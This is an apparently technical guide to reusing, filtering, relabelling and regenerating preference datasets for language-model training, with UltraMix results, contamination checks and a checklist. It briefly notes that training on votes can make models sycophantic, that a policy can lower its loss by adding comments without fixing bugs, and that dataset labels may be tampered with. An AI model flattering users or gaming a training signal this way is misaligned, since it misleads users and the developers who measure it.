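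Filtering can also strengthen a bias. In the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, the chosen answer was the longer one in 55% of pairs. Suppose a reward model scores the longer answer higher 70% of the time, regardless of quality. Its ranking would match the label in 0.55 × 0.7 + 0.45 × 0.3 = 52% of pairs. Keeping only those pairs would raise the share in which the chosen answer is longer from 55% to 74%, without changing any labels.

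On HelpSteer3-Preference, keeping only the pairs on which the reward model agreed with the label raised both leaderboard averages by 0.3 to 0.5 points for Llama and Qwen. Keeping only the 40% of pairs with the widest reward gaps lowered them by 0.2 to 1.5 points. Part of that drop may come from having fewer pairs, but it is also consistent with He and colleagues' finding that very wide margins do harm.

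Djuhera and colleagues then combined the five datasets into a smaller one called UltraMix. Their first version followed these rules:

1. Keep a record only if a language model rated its prompt "good" or "excellent" and harder than "very easy".
2. Require the reward model to prefer the chosen answer.
3. Drop the quarter of each dataset whose chosen answers scored lowest. For the code data, keep only the top fifth.
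4. If a prompt appears more than once, keep the record whose chosen answer scored highest.

This left 170,000 pairs. The resulting Llama model was barely better overall than one trained on the Tülu 3 data, and worse at following checkable instructions, competition mathematics and programming. The filters had removed useful records for those skills, so Djuhera and colleagues put some back:

| Preference data | Pairs | IFEval | MATH | HumanEval | Overall |
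|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | 273,000 | 80.4 | 22.7 | 67.2 | 54.0 |
| First filtered version | 170,000 | 79.4 | 21.2 | 65.6 | 54.2 |
| More mathematics and code | 187,000 | 80.2 | 22.0 | 68.1 | 55.4 |
| More questions of fact and reasoning (UltraMix) | 190,000 | 81.1 | 23.6 | 69.1 | 56.0 |

UltraMix has 30% fewer pairs than the Tülu 3 data but beat it on all eight models, so luck is an unlikely explanation. However, Djuhera and colleagues decided what to add after seeing which benchmark scores lagged, then tested UltraMix on the same benchmarks. Its lead may therefore be smaller on other tests.

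It is also surprising that a last addition of only 3,000 pairs raised nearly every score, but the published composition suggests a larger change. Between the last two versions, the number of pairs from UltraFeedback fell by about 8,800 and the number from Tülu 3 grew by about 11,700. Because 81% of the final UltraMix comes from Tülu 3, UltraMix is better evidence for carefully filtering one strong dataset than for combining five.

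### New labels for old answers

Unlike filtering, relabelling keeps every pair, but it needs an annotator more accurate than the original one. In the example with 1,000 pairs, replacing all the labels with the reward model's would change 256 of them but leave the number of correct labels at 850. An annotator who is right 95% of the time would raise that number to 950.

Relabelling also makes sense when the developer wants to apply a different standard. In the email example, the original annotator may have preferred the long, flattering summary to the plain one with the wrong date. Relabelling that pair helps little, because both summaries have a fault. But if the dataset stores all four answers to each prompt, as UltraFeedback does, the developer can also choose a new pair, with the accurate two-sentence summary preferred to the flattering one. At the price of GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3,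 rescoring all of UltraFeedback's answers would cost about 2,400 dollars.

Huang and Goyal's experiment with Gemma and Mistral showed that labels can matter a great deal even when the answers stay the same. But new labels add little when the old ones are good. For example, GPT-4o's labels did no better than the originals on Geng and colleagues' pairs from two small Qwen models.

### New answers for old prompts

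Old answers become less useful as models improve. Lambert and colleagues compared their final Tülu 3 mixture with UltraFeedback, whose answers come from a 2023 pool of models. The newer data raised the average score by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter model. They suspect the larger model gained more because it was already better than most of the models in UltraFeedback's pool. This agrees with Geng and colleagues' finding that chosen answers help more as they approach the policy's level.

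The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the answers' age, because the Tülu 3 mixtures are also several times larger and contain different prompts. In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues kept the prompts of three public datasets (HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and MultiPref) but generated new answers and labels with their own pipeline. DPO on the regenerated versions did better than DPO on the originals. Because the answers and labels changed together, we can't tell which mattered more, but a developer can still use the result to choose between an old dataset and a regenerated one.

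Regenerating the answers also lets the developer include the policy's own. It takes less work to replace only some of the old rejected answers with the policy's, and in Pan and colleagues' experiment, replacing them in a tenth of the pairs was enough. This requires no new labels, but the developer should check a sample, because the policy's answer will sometimes be better than the preferred one.

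Building a dataset from new prompts is worth the expense when public prompts don't cover the task. Djuhera and colleagues count 29% of ORPO-DPO-mix as mathematics, but under 4% of UltraFeedback. About 12% of the Tülu 3 data is in languages other than English, compared with 1% to 4% of the other datasets. Filtering or relabelling a dataset can't add a language it lacks. New prompts don't guarantee an improvement, though. Lambert and colleagues wrote new preference data for mathematics and code, found that neither set improved the skill it targeted, and left both out.

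### What comes with the data

A preference triplet records which answer was preferred but not who preferred it. A model trained on HH-RLHF therefore learns from the preferences of the roughly 20 people who produced most of its labels, and using Chatbot Arena's votes to make a model more helpful may also make it more sycophantic. Gaps in the data carry over too, such as the medical, legal and financial questions that HelpSteer3-Preference's annotators had to skip.

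The way a developer built the pairs can also leave unwanted clues about which response is preferred. In Code-Preference-Pairs, the chosen programs contain explanatory comments, and in some pairs the two programs differ only in those comments. A policy can lower its loss on these pairs by writing more comments, without fixing any bugs.

Some public datasets contain benchmark questions, which can make a trained model look better than it is. UltraFeedback drew some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, a popular test of common misconceptions, so Lambert and colleagues removed them. They searched their other datasets as follows:

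1. Divide each test question into tokens, and mark every token that belongs to a run of eight tokens also found in a training prompt.
2. Count the question as overlapping if a single training prompt accounts for more than half of its tokens.
3. Treat the training set as contaminated if more than 2% of a benchmark's questions overlap with it.

This catches a mathematics problem with only a number changed, because the surrounding words still match, but it misses a thoroughly reworded question. Lambert and colleagues had to remove 11.3% of one mathematics dataset and 3.5% of one coding dataset. They checked only the prompts because developers often replace the answers, and doing so doesn't remove contamination.

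UltraMix's five sources include UltraFeedback, and its recipe has no step that removes benchmark questions. The first filtered version made its largest gain over the Tülu 3 data on TruthfulQA. Without that benchmark, it would be 0.1 points behind on average instead of 0.2 ahead, while the final version would still lead by 1.7 points.

Licences can rule out a dataset even if its labels are good. Lambert and colleagues excluded ShareGPT conversations because the users who posted them never agreed to their use in training. They removed the ShareGPT part of UltraFeedback and decided against HelpSteer2, whose human labels were attached to ShareGPT prompts. Many public datasets are collections of other datasets, so the licence on the download page may not cover every part. Regenerating the answers can avoid the terms of the models that wrote the old ones, but the new models have terms too, and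 any legal problems with the prompts remain.

Old answers may contain outdated facts or claim to come from another company's model. Lambert and colleagues filtered for words such as "OpenAI" to catch some of these claims. Someone may also have tampered with a public dataset's labels, so downloading it from the original publisher is safer than using an unofficial copy.

### Checks before training

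A developer can find most of these problems in a few days, for much less than the price of a new dataset:

1. Trace every part of the dataset to its source, and read the terms for both prompts and answers.
2. Search the prompts for questions from the benchmarks that will measure the result.
3. Remove duplicate prompts, especially when combining datasets. The Tülu 3 data already contains many of UltraFeedback's prompts.
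4. Read about a hundred random triplets. Look for identical answers, empty answers, and winners that are hard to justify.
5. Test whether length and formatting alone predict the chosen answer.
6. Have people judge 400 pairs without seeing the labels. At 70 cents each, this costs 280 dollars and measures agreement to within about four or five percentage points.
7. Have a judge compare the policy's own answers with the dataset's chosen answers on a few hundred prompts. If the policy usually wins, the old answers have little left to teach by example.
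8. Train on a small sample at several learning rates, and test skills that the dataset doesn't target as well as those it does.

The results usually point to one of these choices:

| Situation | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| A first experiment, or a small model and little money | Reuse a large, varied dataset, and tune the learning rate |
| Good answers, but people often disagree with the labels | Filter, then check that no type of task has nearly disappeared |
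| Several good answers per prompt, but the wrong standard for choosing between them | Relabel, and select new pairs |
| The policy writes better answers than the dataset contains | Keep the prompts, and regenerate answers and labels |
| Good chosen answers, but few examples of the policy's own mistakes | Replace about a tenth of the rejected answers with the policy's own |
| A broad dataset that lacks one skill | Mix in a small specialised set, and watch the other skills |
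| A new language or field, or prompts with legal problems | Build a new dataset |
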